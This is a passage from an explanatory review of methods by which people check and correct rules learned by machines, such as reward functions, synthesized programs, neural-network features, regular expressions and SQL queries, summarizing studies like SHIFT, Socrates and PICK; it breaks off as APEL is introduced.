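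Comparing two functions that differ in many ways can be hard, so Mindermann and colleagues also propose a simpler question. The learner fixes most of the weights and asks Alice to set one or a few, perhaps by moving a slider and watching how the behavior changes.

In simulations by Mindermann and colleagues, after as few as five questions, choosing from small random sets led to better decisions in new environments than choosing once from the full set. Selecting the sets carefully improved the decisions further. The method could also learn a more complicated reward function from questions about simple weighted sums. But no real person answered these questions. The simulated designer made errors in exactly the way the learner assumed. It was also as reliable with large sets as with small ones, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic.

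The 65% accuracy in the hunger and thirst experiment suggests that real answers would be much noisier if people only read the functions. Mindermann and colleagues expected designers to look at the behavior each function produces, which is feasible for a small set. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which extends the method, the question is also which function best encourages the desired behavior. But people's choices can't provide information about something missing from the training environment. If none of the flights on offer is overnight, Alice's answers give no information about overnight flights.

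### Accepting and rejecting parts of a program

A person reading a wrong program may notice that one line is clearly bad and another clearly good. Rejecting the whole program would waste this information. *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) presents a tool that lets programmers give feedback on parts of a program.

Suppose a developer wants a program that finds the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a text. The tool starts from one example, a string of letters in which "bd" is the most frequent pair. That string also happens to end in "bd", so the first candidate just returns the last two letters. The developer could answer with a new example, such as "cababc", where the result should be "ab". With this tool, the developer can also mark parts of the program in three ways:

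- *Remove*: no future candidate may contain this step or sequence of steps.
- *Retain*: every future candidate must contain it.
- *Affix*: every future candidate must begin with it.

The tool prints the intermediate result next to each line, so a developer can tell what an unfamiliar function did to the example.

In the experiment, 32 developers wrote three short programs in Scala, a language that 24 of them did not know. One group could only give examples, another could only mark parts, and a third could do both. The ranges below cover the three tasks.

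| Feedback allowed | Median seconds per round | Median number of rounds | Accepted programs that worked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 71–168 | 2–4 | 28 of 32 |
| Marks on parts only | 50–61 | 8–15 | 18 of 24 |
| Both | 54–96 | 7.5–8 | 24 of 29 |

Marking parts was quicker than inventing an example, and people who could do either mostly marked parts. But each mark ruled out less than an example did, so they needed more rounds and saved no time overall. Peleg and colleagues also found that marks took more rounds than examples when an expert who knew the answer chose the feedback. To reach a program that finds the median of a list, the expert needed 6 candidates with examples, 14 with marks and 9 with both.

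People who could only mark parts of a program also accepted wrong programs more often, although the numbers are small. Peleg and colleagues attribute this to the group seeing intermediate results for only the initial example. Marking a line doesn't give the reader a new example on which they might see the program fail.

People can use marks to reject redundant steps, which they can't do with examples. If a program reverses a list twice, the two steps cancel out, so the program gives the same output on every example as it would without them. More generally, Peleg and colleagues prove that examples can never rule out a step that appears in some program equivalent to the target. This annoyed participants, who kept seeing steps they thought were useless. Removing such steps matters to someone who has to maintain the code, but not to someone who only cares what the rule does.

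### Removing features inside a network

A person can sometimes inspect what a trained neural network relies on, even though it has no written rules to mark. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this kind of inspection to correct a classifier whose training data fit two rules equally well. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could just as well have learned to detect gender.

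Their method, called SHIFT, works as follows:

1. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits the language model's internal activity x into a sum of features, x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x). Each vᵢ is a fixed pattern of activity and fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is present, which is zero for most features on any given text. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε(x) is whatever the features fail to capture.
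2. The method estimates how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero, and keeps the features with large effects. Here there were 67.
3. A person looks at the texts that activate each feature most and at the words it makes more or less likely, and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
4. The method sets the irrelevant features to zero. It can then retrain the classifier on the original data.

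Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including one that responded to words about women in women's biographies. They kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN". They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the prediction matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

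| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is impressive because the person never saw a male nurse or a female professor. SHIFT doesn't need even unlabeled examples of such exceptions, whereas DivDis needed at least unlabeled pictures of cows on sand. No one has to list the candidate rules in advance, either. The person decides whether to keep or remove each of 67 features, and those decisions pick out one of 2⁶⁷ possible classifiers.

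The test was also easy for a reader. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that removing 10 features from the model's first layer, where it represents individual words, gives 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Most of the benefit can therefore come from recognizing features for words such as "she". The post concludes that the dataset is too simple to validate SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Marks and colleagues also made the judgments themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well other people would judge the features.

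It is less clear how far people can trust their reading of such features. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as far more interpretable than raw activity. Human raters gave the features in this task an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for individual neurons. But these ratings measure whether a feature seems to make sense, and people in the capture-the-flag experiment were confident about specifications they had misread.

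Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a feature by its topic, such as politics, and overlooked its grammatical role, such as plural nouns. This mistake could lead someone to remove a feature that the task needs. The features also leave out 1–15% of the variation in the model's activity, so an unwanted rule could remain there undetected.

### What makes a rule readable

Length is a poor guide to whether people will understand a rule. In the capture-the-flag study, neither the number of symbols nor the depth of nesting significantly predicted accuracy, although people were slightly less accurate on longer specifications. The reward functions had only a few weights and still misled experts.

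How much the reader has to work out to predict the behavior from the text seems to matter more. A person can decide that a feature for "she" has no place in a classifier of professions if they know only what the feature responds to. To approve a temporal-logic specification, they have to consider every plan it allows. A reward function is harder still to judge, because its effects depend on what an agent will discover during training. Rules made of parts that people can judge separately are therefore good candidates for reading, especially if each part comes with an example of what it does.

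People can know a notation and still misread rules written in it. Siu, Leahy and Mann cite a study of students learning Z, another specification language, who recognized its symbols 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. Other research on Z found that even trained computer scientists relied on habits from everyday language, for example by treating a case as relevant because it used the same words as the rule. This may be why translating formulas into English helped so little. Greenman and colleagues found that people also misread "eventually" and "until", and sometimes overlooked an operator or added one that wasn't there.

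Negation and nesting may cause trouble too, but the evidence is mixed. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, the question people got wrong most often (32% correct) contained a negation, but other questions with negations were no harder than average.

People's most consistent error is accepting a rule because it works in the case that comes to mind. A learner that shows its rules should therefore treat "yes, that looks right" as weak evidence, however confident the person is. It can get more useful feedback by pointing to a part where the candidate rules differ and showing what each rule does in the same situation.

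## Multiple-choice questions about what the rules do

A learner can also ask what should happen in a situation where the candidate rules behave differently, without showing the rules themselves. The person then doesn't have to predict behavior from a formula or a program. Socrates, the tool that Barnaby and colleagues built, writes such questions automatically. If a table has several rows for the same user, for example, the question might be whether the output should have one row per user, one row per user and date, or one row per original record. The person picks an answer, and Socrates discards every candidate program that would do something else.

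### A question about Alice's photographs

The question for Alice, who wants to blur every face except her own, also says where people stand, which brings in a fourth candidate program. In full, the imaginary photograph shows three people:

- Alice is blonde and smiling, and is not the leftmost person.
- Person X is smiling but not blonde, and is the leftmost person.
- Person Y is blonde but not smiling, and is not the leftmost person.

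This is how Alice's answer about who should stay unblurred sorts the four candidates:

| Candidate program | Who stays unblurred | Answer that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everyone but Alice | Alice | "Only Alice" |
| Blur everyone who is not smiling | Alice and X | "Alice and Person X" |
| Blur everyone who is not blonde | Alice and Y | "Alice and Person Y" |
| Blur everyone but the leftmost person | X | "None of the above" |

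Each answer keeps one of these programs and removes the other three. The last program would blur Alice herself, so it falls under "none of the above". Alice might also pick that answer because no candidate does what she wants, and Socrates would then keep a wrong program.

The photograph needs several people because a program can only blur a face or leave it alone. One face allows only two results, so some of the four programs would give the same result. Three faces allow eight, which is enough to tell all four programs apart.

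### What makes a question valid and useful

Formally, a question consists of a condition φ on the input and answers ψ₁ to ψₖ, which are conditions on the output. A program P matches answer ψᵢ if its output meets ψᵢ for every input that meets φ. Computer scientists write this as {φ} P {ψᵢ} and call it a Hoare triple. A question is *valid* if it has two properties:

- *Mutual exclusion*: no candidate matches more than one answer.
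- *Coverage*: every candidate matches at least one answer.

"Alice stays unblurred" and "Person X stays unblurred" could not both be answers to the same question, because the program that looks for smiles matches both. Coverage applies only to the candidates, so a question may have no answer that fits what a person wants.

A valid question can still be a poor one if almost all the candidates match the same answer. Barnaby and colleagues therefore define a question's *disambiguation power*. If V is the version space and Vᵢ is the set of candidates that match answer i, it is

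DP = 1 − maxᵢ |Vᵢ| / |V|

This is the fraction of candidates that even the least helpful answer would remove, or one minus the largest group's share. It is 0.75 for the four programs above. If 100 candidates split into groups of 70, 10, 10 and 10, it is 0.3, because the person may pick the answer that keeps 70 of them.

The measure treats all programs as equally likely. A rule that few people would want, such as one that blurs everyone but the leftmost person, counts as much as one that blurs everyone but Alice. A rule also gets more weight if the version space contains many equivalent programs for it.

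### How Socrates writes a question

A good question should also be easy to understand. Barnaby and colleagues score each question by its disambiguation power minus λ times its complexity, which depends on the length of its logical conditions. The constant λ sets how much complexity matters. Searching every combination of situation and answers would take too long, so Socrates chooses the situation first and then the answers, which can miss the question with the best overall score. The steps are:

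1. For each pair of candidates, work out conditions under which they are certain to give different outputs.
2. Combine some of these conditions into one situation that separates as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for each condition.
3. Group the candidates that behave identically in that situation.
4. Merge the groups into a few answers, usually three or four, that keep similar numbers of candidates.
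5. For each answer, find the shortest statement that fits all of its programs and rules out the rest.
6. Have a language model, GPT-4o, put the situation and the answers into plain English.

Socrates repeats this after each answer until all the remaining programs are equivalent.

Barnaby and colleagues use three programs that brighten faces to illustrate how Socrates chooses a situation. One brightens faces with brown hair, another brightens smiling faces, and the third brightens faces above a guitar. A brown-haired, unsmiling face next to something that isn't a guitar separates the first program from the other two, and so separates two of the three pairs of programs. A smiling blonde face above a guitar also separates two pairs, but describing it takes five conditions instead of four, so Socrates uses the first situation.

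When Socrates merges groups, it can describe each answer only with simple facts joined by "and". Suppose it had to reduce Alice's four answers to three. It could merge "only Alice" with "Alice and Person Y", since "Alice is unblurred and Person X is blurred" is true of both and of neither of the others. It could not merge "Alice and Person X" with "Alice and Person Y", because the only fact they share is that Alice is unblurred, which is also true of "only Alice". Merging also lowers the disambiguation power, from 0.75 with four answers to 0.5 with three.

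An answer doesn't have to describe everything a program does. In another example, three programs all add a column of sums to a table. One of them first deletes rows that start with a negative number, and another first deletes rows that start with zero. Socrates describes a table whose two rows start with −1 and 0, and offers these answers:

- The output has two rows.
- It has one row, which starts with 0.
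- It has one row, which starts with −1.

The question leaves out the column of sums because all three programs add it. This keeps the answers short, but someone who doesn't want the column has no way to say so.

To see which steps mattered, Barnaby and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without the search for short statements, the answers became almost three times as complex. Grouping programs at random raised the number of questions by 84%. Using any condition that separates two programs, instead of the best combination, doubled the number of questions but made each one about a third shorter.

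### How well people answered

Barnaby and colleagues tested the questions on 18 computer science students, who had programming experience but did not know the tools. Each student worked in three of four domains: reshaping tables, restructuring JSON (a format for nested data), editing photographs and searching for photographs. In each domain they did one task with Socrates and one with a tool that asks for instance labels, which are the right outputs for given inputs. Students gave these labels by writing out a table or JSON object or by selecting the right objects in a photograph.

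The students worked on assigned tasks rather than their own. They had two minutes to study a short description and an example, and then answered all of the tool's questions. An answer was correct if it agreed with a reference program.

| Domain | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, supplying outputs | Seconds, multiple choice | Seconds, supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
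| JSON | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Photo editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Photo search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The overall difference in accuracy was significant (p = 0.00004). The difference in time was significant only for tables, probably because typing out a table is slow. In both photograph domains, multiple choice took a few seconds longer. Each of the 18 students worked in three of the four domains, so the figures for a single domain come from only 13 or 14 people on average.

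### Where the improvement comes from

Barnaby and colleagues report that people answered multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately. This is a relative gain, from 64.1% to 88.5%. The difference is 24 percentage points overall, but only 7 for tables. The relative change in the error rate is larger, a fall of about two thirds, from 35.9% to 11.5%.

Some of the gain must come from guessing. Someone who picks one of four answers at random is right a quarter of the time, while a random table is almost never right. A simple correction assumes that a share k of answers come from people who know the answer and that the rest are random guesses. Then

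0.885 = k + (1 − k)/4

which gives k = 0.85. With three options instead of four, k is 0.83. Both are well above 64.1%, so pure guessing explains only a small part of the difference.

Small slips probably explain more. In one table task, students had to count the messages for each address, and one wrote 2 instead of 3. This made the whole table wrong, even though the student apparently understood the task. Someone who makes the same slip while choosing among a few answers may still recognize the right one.

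Mistakes in a free answer are easier to catch, however. A table with a miscounted total probably matches none of the candidate programs, so a tool could detect the problem and ask again. A wrong choice in a valid question always matches some of the candidates, so Socrates discards the intended program without any sign of an error.

In the photograph domains, many errors came from missing something in the picture, not from misunderstanding. Students overlooked a small, blurry, partly hidden bicycle, and the software that tagged the objects missed others entirely. Socrates avoids such errors by describing an imaginary photograph in words. This is an advantage, but it doesn't show that people find questions about rules easier to think about than questions about cases.

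Whether some of the errors were really errors is also debatable. In one JSON task, students had to match names to ID numbers. One student left out an object that had no ID, whereas the reference program included it with an empty value. The part of the task description that Barnaby and colleagues print does not mention missing IDs. Someone working on their own data might know which result they wanted, or realize that they hadn't decided. The study could not measure this because it tested how well people applied someone else's description.

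The two tools differed in several ways. Socrates offered options instead of asking for a free answer, and described situations in words instead of showing them. Barnaby and colleagues did not include a condition that showed people a real input and let them choose among possible outputs, which would help separate the effects of these differences. *Active Programming by Example with a Natural Language Prior* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used this format to help non-programmers label requests with the right program. The tool constructs an input on which the likely programs tend to give different outputs, then asks which output fits the request.

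*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) provides older evidence that choices among concrete results help. It describes FlashProg, a tool that learns to extract data from text. When its candidate programs would extract different passages, FlashProg shows the passages in the user's document and asks which one to highlight, if either. In a study with 29 people, these questions significantly reduced errors without taking more time. But the study compared them with an interface that asked no questions, so it doesn't show that choosing outputs works better than supplying them.

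FlashProg also let people read the candidate program in English and replace parts of it. Only 13 of the 29 people used this feature, while 27 used the questions. Mayer and colleagues think one reason is that the questions showed people possible mistakes, whereas people who read the program had to find them on their own.

### What 88.5% means for a whole task

Socrates needed an average of 4.4 questions per task, and a single wrong answer can permanently remove the intended program. If people answer each question correctly 88.5% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting every answer right is about 58% (0.885^4.4). The accuracy for a single question therefore overstates how reliable the method would be in use.

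The number of questions also affects the comparison between the two formats. For JSON, Socrates needed 5.6 questions on average, while SampleSy, the tool that asked for outputs, needed 2.6. The same calculation gives a 25% chance of an error-free session with Socrates and 20% with SampleSy, even though people were much more accurate on each Socrates question. One likely reason Socrates needed more questions is that a multiple-choice answer separates at most about four groups of programs, while a free answer can separate many.

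A similar trade-off applies to the length of the questions. In the test without an optimized situation, the shorter questions took about 8.9 rounds, twice as many. To match the 58% chance above, people would have to answer each one correctly 94% of the time. They might, but Barnaby and colleagues tested the shorter questions only in simulation.

### Tests with a perfect answerer

Barnaby and colleagues also ran Socrates on 157 tasks with a simulated user who always answered correctly. They started each task with two examples and a set of programs that fit them, and repeated everything five times with different examples. They counted a task as solved only if the final program behaved like the reference program on every possible input, which they checked by hand.

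| Domain | Tasks | Average number of candidates | Solved by Socrates | Solved by the best label-based tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 80 | 50 | 100% | 80.3% |
| JSON | 15 | 96 | 100% | 64.0% |
| Photo editing | 37 | 1,096 | 100% | 84.9% |
| Photo search | 25 | 319 | 100% | 86.4% |

The number of questions was similar for all the tools except on JSON. Socrates used an average of 4.1 questions for photo editing. Four questions that each split the candidates into four equal groups would reduce 1,096 candidates to about four. Socrates can stop with more than one candidate left because the remaining programs may all be equivalent.

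The label-based tools also received no wrong answers, so their failures have another cause. They choose their questions from a fixed set of inputs, such as 75 tables or about 270 photographs. Once all the remaining programs agree on that set, the tools return one of them at random, even though the programs may differ on other inputs. Socrates compares the programs' logic instead, so it can find a difference that none of the inputs in the set would reveal.

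SmartLabel, the tool for photographs from *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025), sometimes failed for a different reason. Its programs rely on neural networks that can mislabel a photograph, so it works with sets of possible labels that very probably include the right one. Occasionally a set omits the right label, and the tool may then discard the intended program.

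Agreement on only a fixed set of data is a serious weakness for a program that will process new data every week. It matters less to someone who wants to blur the faces in one existing album, because the program needs to handle just the photographs in that album correctly.

The perfect score is not very surprising, because Barnaby and colleagues prove that Socrates always finds a program equivalent to the intended one if the intended program is among finitely many candidates and the person answers every question correctly. The experiments met both conditions by design. They also provide evidence that the tool's shortcuts did no harm. One shortcut is to build each question from a random sample of the candidates, so a program outside the sample might not match any of the answers. Another is to analyze loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions.

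In practice, the condition that the intended program is among the candidates may be the harder one to meet.

### When the wording misleads

Socrates reasons about logical formulas, but the person sees GPT-4o's English translations of them. Barnaby and colleagues acknowledge that a bad translation could make someone pick the wrong answer. They consider the risk negligible because the formulas use a small, fixed set of terms, and they say that language models are highly reliable in this setting.

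A single missing word in a description could make Socrates discard the right program. Suppose the description of Person Y said "smiling" instead of "not smiling". If Alice wanted to keep all smiling faces, she would now want all three people unblurred. That isn't one of the options, so she would truthfully choose "none of the above", and Socrates would discard the program she wanted and keep the one that looks for the leftmost person. The same mistake would make no difference if she wanted to keep only her own face, so errors of this kind could be hard to notice in testing.

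*PhotoScout* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Barnaby and colleagues cite as evidence that language models are reliable, gives only weak support for that claim. It describes an image-search tool that uses GPT to explain its search programs in English. The study measured how well 25 people found photographs, but not whether the explanations were accurate. Only two participants found the explanations useful, and many did not notice them.

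*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) gives better support for the claim that mistranslations are rare. It describes turning first-order logic into readable English as relatively straightforward, and notes that even a program with fixed grammar rules can do it. Socrates uses first-order logic, and current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so the claim is plausible, although Barnaby and colleagues did not report an error rate.

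Fixed rules would avoid random mistakes, but they can produce clumsy English. The simplest templates Mayer and colleagues used in FlashProg gave phrases like "the char number 1 of line 1", and they needed extra rules to turn the whole instruction into "extract the second line". Someone also has to update such rules by hand whenever the programming language changes.

A tool could also check each translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which studies translation from English into logic, lists typical mistakes such as a lost negation, "some" in place of "all", and two names in the wrong order. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) looks for such mistakes by having one model translate a formal statement into English without seeing the original request. A second model then judges whether the translation means the same thing as the request. Socrates could run a similar check in reverse,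 with a model that has seen only the English question translating it back into logic and a solver checking whether the result is equivalent to the original formula.

Even an accurate translation can influence the answer. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the best-known example, in which the same certain outcome for 600 people is described as either 200 saved or 400 dead. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and to gamble when they read about deaths. The polling firm YouGov reports that the number, order and wording of answer options can all change survey results considerably.

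These effects should be weaker when people already know what they want. Alice knows whose face to blur, however the question is worded. The student with the missing ID might be easier to sway, since "keep every object" sounds careful and "add empty values" sounds sloppy, although both describe the same output. Wording therefore matters most in questions about details that a person has never considered, and a tool that looks for differences between programs is likely to produce many of these questions.

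The standard way to measure such effects is to give different wordings to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers, as Pew Research Center does in its surveys. Barnaby and colleagues did not vary the wording or report results by answer position. A tool could at least shuffle the options. It could also show a worked example next to each one so that the person doesn't have to rely on the description alone.

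### Starting from the question instead of the programs

Socrates works only where a solver can calculate what each program does. Anyone applying it to a new domain has to provide a way to generate candidate programs, a way to analyze them, and a vocabulary for describing inputs and outputs. This is manageable for a small language of photo edits, but much harder for general-purpose code.

*CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that works in the opposite order, for code written by language models. A model reads the request and proposes questions about it, each with two plausible answers. It works in rounds, sometimes looking at the questions it already has and sometimes starting fresh, and stops after two rounds in a row produce nothing new. For each question, the model then writes two completed versions of the request, one for each answer. The method keeps a question only if the two versions lead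 to programs that behave differently, so the person isn't asked about distinctions that have no effect.

Having a language model write the questions requires no special vocabulary, and because the questions start out in plain English, there is no formula to mistranslate. But two answers proposed by a language model may both be wrong, whereas Socrates can prove that every candidate it analyzed matches one of the answers.

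## Choosing a rule by judging contrasting examples

A person can also choose a rule without reading it or a description of what it does. The learner shows a few cases on which the candidate rules disagree, and the person says yes or no to each. Each answer counts in favor of some candidates and against the others. DivDis chose between its heads this way, using labels on disputed pictures. PICK, a tool built by Prasad and colleagues, does the same for formal rules that people often misread, such as patterns for matching text.

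### Finding cases that separate the rules

One request in PICK's experiments was for a regular expression that accepts valid times on a 24-hour clock, with two digits each for the hour and the minute. The four candidates were, in words:

- A: hours from 0 to 23, with no leading zero
- B: a 12-hour clock, with an optional leading zero and an optional "am" or "pm"
- C: hours from 00 to 23, always with two digits (the right rule)
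- D: any two digits, a colon, and any two digits

In the original notation, C is `([01][0-9]|2[0-3]):[0-5][0-9]`. People have to read carefully to tell it apart from the others, but they can see that 25:70 isn't a time without knowing the notation.

| Case | A | B | C | D | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | no |
| 09:30 | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts | yes |
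| 14:30 | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts | yes |
| 25:70 | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | no |

PICK finds such cases by comparing the sets of strings that the rules accept. If L(A) is the set for rule A, then L(A) \ L(C) contains the strings that A accepts and C rejects. PICK can draw one case from this set, such as 9:30, and another from L(C) \ L(A), such as 09:30. Sometimes one set contains the other. For example, D accepts everything that C accepts, so PICK would show one case that both accept, such as 14:30, and one that only D accepts, such as 25:70.

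Some cases are more informative than others. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, show that the best single question to ask next is the one whose answer is most uncertain. They measure this by the entropy of the answer,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the total probability of the candidates that would give answer a. If the four rules above are equally likely, they split two against two on 9:30, so the answer is worth 1 bit. They split three against one on each of the other cases, which are worth 0.81 bits. After a "no" to 9:30, only C and D remain. The case 25:70 is then worth 1 bit, and 09:30 and 14:30 are worth nothing because C and D agree on them.

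Tiwari and colleagues prove that finding the shortest series of questions is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. They instead pick the best next question each time, which doesn't always give the shortest series.

PICK stops looking for a better case after about a second, partly because Prasad and colleagues doubt that mathematically optimal questions help much when people misjudge some of the cases. The most informative case may also be a poor one to show a person. The string 10-10-2012 might separate several date patterns very well, but a "yes" to it doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first. A "yes" to 22-04-2012 would show that the day comes first. PICK therefore also uses a language model to suggest interesting cases.

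### A run with Unix file paths

PICK counts the votes for and against each candidate rule. When the person accepts a case, every rule that accepts it gets a vote for, and every rule that rejects it gets a vote against. When the person rejects a case, every rule that accepts it gets a vote against, but the other rules get no vote. If they got a vote for, a rule could win just because the person had rejected everything else. PICK drops a rule after two votes against it, so a single mistake can't remove the right one. A rule needs at least one vote for it to win.

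Prasad and colleagues illustrate this with a person who asked for a pattern that matches Unix file paths. A language model wrote four candidate rules, R1 to R4, and the person judged two pairs of strings. The table gives each rule's votes for and against after each judgment.

| Round | String | Judgment | Rules that accept it | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/a/a` | accept | R1, R4 | 1–0 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–0 |
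| 1 | `../a/` | accept | R2, R4 | 1–1 | 1–1 | 0–2, out | 2–0 |
| 2 | `/a` | accept | R1, R4 | 2–1 | 1–2, out | 0–3 | 3–0 |
| 2 | `//` | reject | R1 | 2–2, out | 1–2 | 0–3 | 3–0 |

R4 wins with three votes for it and none against. The last judgment added nothing to its score, because rejecting a string never counts in favor of a rule. PICK kept counting votes for R3 even after dropping it, because the person can change an earlier judgment, which may bring a rule back.

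The first pair was as informative as two yes-or-no questions can be. R1 accepts only the first string, R2 only the second, R3 neither and R4 both, so each of the four possible pairs of answers matches a different rule. The second round was needed only to guard against mistaken answers.

### Judging examples compared with reading the rules

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regular expressions and on access-control policies, which state who may do what with a resource. In each study, they recruited three groups of 50 people online, all of whom said they had programming experience. One group read the candidate rules and picked one without help. The other two groups judged examples in PICK, and only one of these groups could also see the candidates. Everyone worked from a written description of the rule, and an answer was correct if the person ended with the right candidate. In the dates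 problem, none of the four candidates was right, so the correct answer was to reject them all.

In the table, † marks a significant difference from the group that only read the rules (p < 0.05).

| Problem | Read the rules only | Judged examples, rules shown | Judged examples, rules hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% † | 72% † |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% † |
| Dates | 26% | 70% † | 66% † |
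| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% † | 70% † |
| Gradebook policy | 46% | 68% † | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

On average, people who only read the rules got 40% of the regular expressions and 44% of the policies right. People who saw examples but not the rules averaged 70% and 67%.

The differences for the a-and-b words and the dates are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for both groups). The results for times (p = 0.02) and the gradebook (p = 0.04) are not convincing individually, because the two studies involved 21 comparisons, and about one of those would fall below 0.05 by chance if there were no real differences. But both groups that judged examples did better than the readers on all seven problems, which makes a general benefit quite likely.

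In the a-and-b problem, words had to have at least two letters and a "b" in every even position. Only 11 of the 50 people who chose by reading the expressions picked the right one, while 19 picked one that looks almost the same but accepts only words of even length. Someone shown the word "aba" would probably notice that it fits the description, and accepting it would count against the even-length expression, which rejects it.

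Experience with regular expressions did little to prevent such mistakes. Averaging the scores that Prasad and colleagues report gives about 44% for readers who used regular expressions regularly and 39% for everyone else. They point out that none of the 13 regular users solved both the a-and-b problem and the dates problem, but fewer than one would be expected to do so if the 13 were as accurate as the whole group and their results on the two problems were independent.

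Examples helped least with variable names, and one wrong candidate rule may explain why. The description allowed names that start with a letter or an underscore, followed by any number of letters, digits or underscores. The wrong rule differs from the right one only on names made entirely of underscores, so to choose correctly between them, a person has to accept something like "\_" or "\_\_" as a variable name. Such names fit the description but look wrong, so people may well have rejected them.

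In the policy study, Prasad and colleagues made the wrong candidates by changing the right policy so that it allowed more requests, fewer requests, or a partly different set. Policies are easy to misread because one person can have several roles. For instance, someone reading a rule about students may forget that a teaching assistant may also be a student.

The people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the readers to end up with no policy at all, whereas readers who failed mostly chose a wrong policy that resembled the right one. Ending up with no policy at least alerts the person to a problem, but someone who picks a slightly wrong policy may not find out until it lets the wrong person in. Prasad and colleagues had not planned this comparison and did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

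The experiments don't isolate why examples helped. People in PICK had to make several judgments before they got a result, so they probably spent longer on each problem than people who could click on an expression and move on. Prasad and colleagues don't report times, because they couldn't tell whether participants were doing something else in between. Some of the benefit may come from the extra time spent thinking. Extra time seems unlikely to explain all of it, since making people draw routes in the capture-the-flag experiments doubled their time and barely improved their accuracy.

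### Whether to show the rules as well

An expert who can see the rules may better understand what each example is testing. But someone who misunderstands the notation may let the rules influence their judgment of the examples, and would then repeat the mistake the examples should have corrected.

Prasad and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between showing and hiding the rules on any of the seven problems. Accuracy was higher on four problems when the rules were hidden, higher on two when they were shown, and equal on one. The largest gap was 18 percentage points, on the times problem (p = 0.06). With only 50 people in each group, the study could easily miss a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that hiding the rules makes no difference.

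Most people still wanted to see the rules. In each of the two PICK groups in the regular-expression study, 44 of 50 said that a list of candidates was or would be useful. But only 2 of the 14 advanced users who had worked without the list said they would have confidently picked an expression on every problem without testing it on examples.

### Novices and temporal logic

For temporal logic, Prasad and colleagues took their problems from two earlier studies in which people trained in the logic had translated English sentences into formulas. The candidates were the formulas those people had written, including their mistakes.

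Each problem described a panel of colored lights. In one, whenever the red light was on, the blue light had to be on at that moment or later. The right formula is G(r → F(b)), where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or later". One wrong candidate was r → F(b), which leaves out the G and so applies only to the first moment. Suppose the red light is off at first, then comes on and stays on, while the blue light never comes on. This sequence satisfies the wrong formula, but anyone who understands the English sentence can reject it.

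The 50 people who used PICK did not need to know temporal logic and never saw the formulas. They reached the correct formula in 56% of cases (84 of 150). In the two earlier studies, trained people wrote a correct formula in 43% (104 of 240) and 44% (59 of 134) of cases.

Comparing the novices with the experts isn't fair, because their tasks were different. The experts had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices only had to reach a right answer that was already on a list. Still, the novices were not just guessing. The three problems had three, seven and nine candidates, so random choice would have been right about 20% of the time.

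Most of the novices' lead also came from one problem, in which the red light had to be on exactly once. In the analysis Prasad and colleagues published with their data, the novices' odds of being right on it were about six times those of the trained people in either study. On the problem with the red and blue lights, the novices' odds were 0.47 and 0.64 times those of the trained people in the two studies, although neither difference was significant. A better test would include a group of trained people choosing from the same list of formulas, which the study did not have.

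People who found the right formula made a median of 8 judgments with three candidates, 16 with seven and 14 with nine. With perfect answers and ideal cases, they would have needed only 2, 3 and 4. Much of the difference arose because the studies, as a safeguard, required four votes for a rule instead of one before it could win. The number of judgments did not keep growing with the number of candidates, which makes sense because each judgment counts for or against all of them.

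### Choosing among the results of database queries

A yes-or-no judgment can split the candidate rules into only two groups. If the rules produce outputs, a person can choose among several of them, which can split the candidates into more groups. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) uses such choices to let people who don't know SQL, the standard language for database queries, find the right query for a request in English.

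One request in their paper is "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." A plausible but wrong query returns the first names that appear in both the list of cat owners and the list of dog owners. The error is hard to spot in the code but obvious with a tiny database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The query returns "Alice", although neither student owns both.

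Their method, APEL, works as follows:

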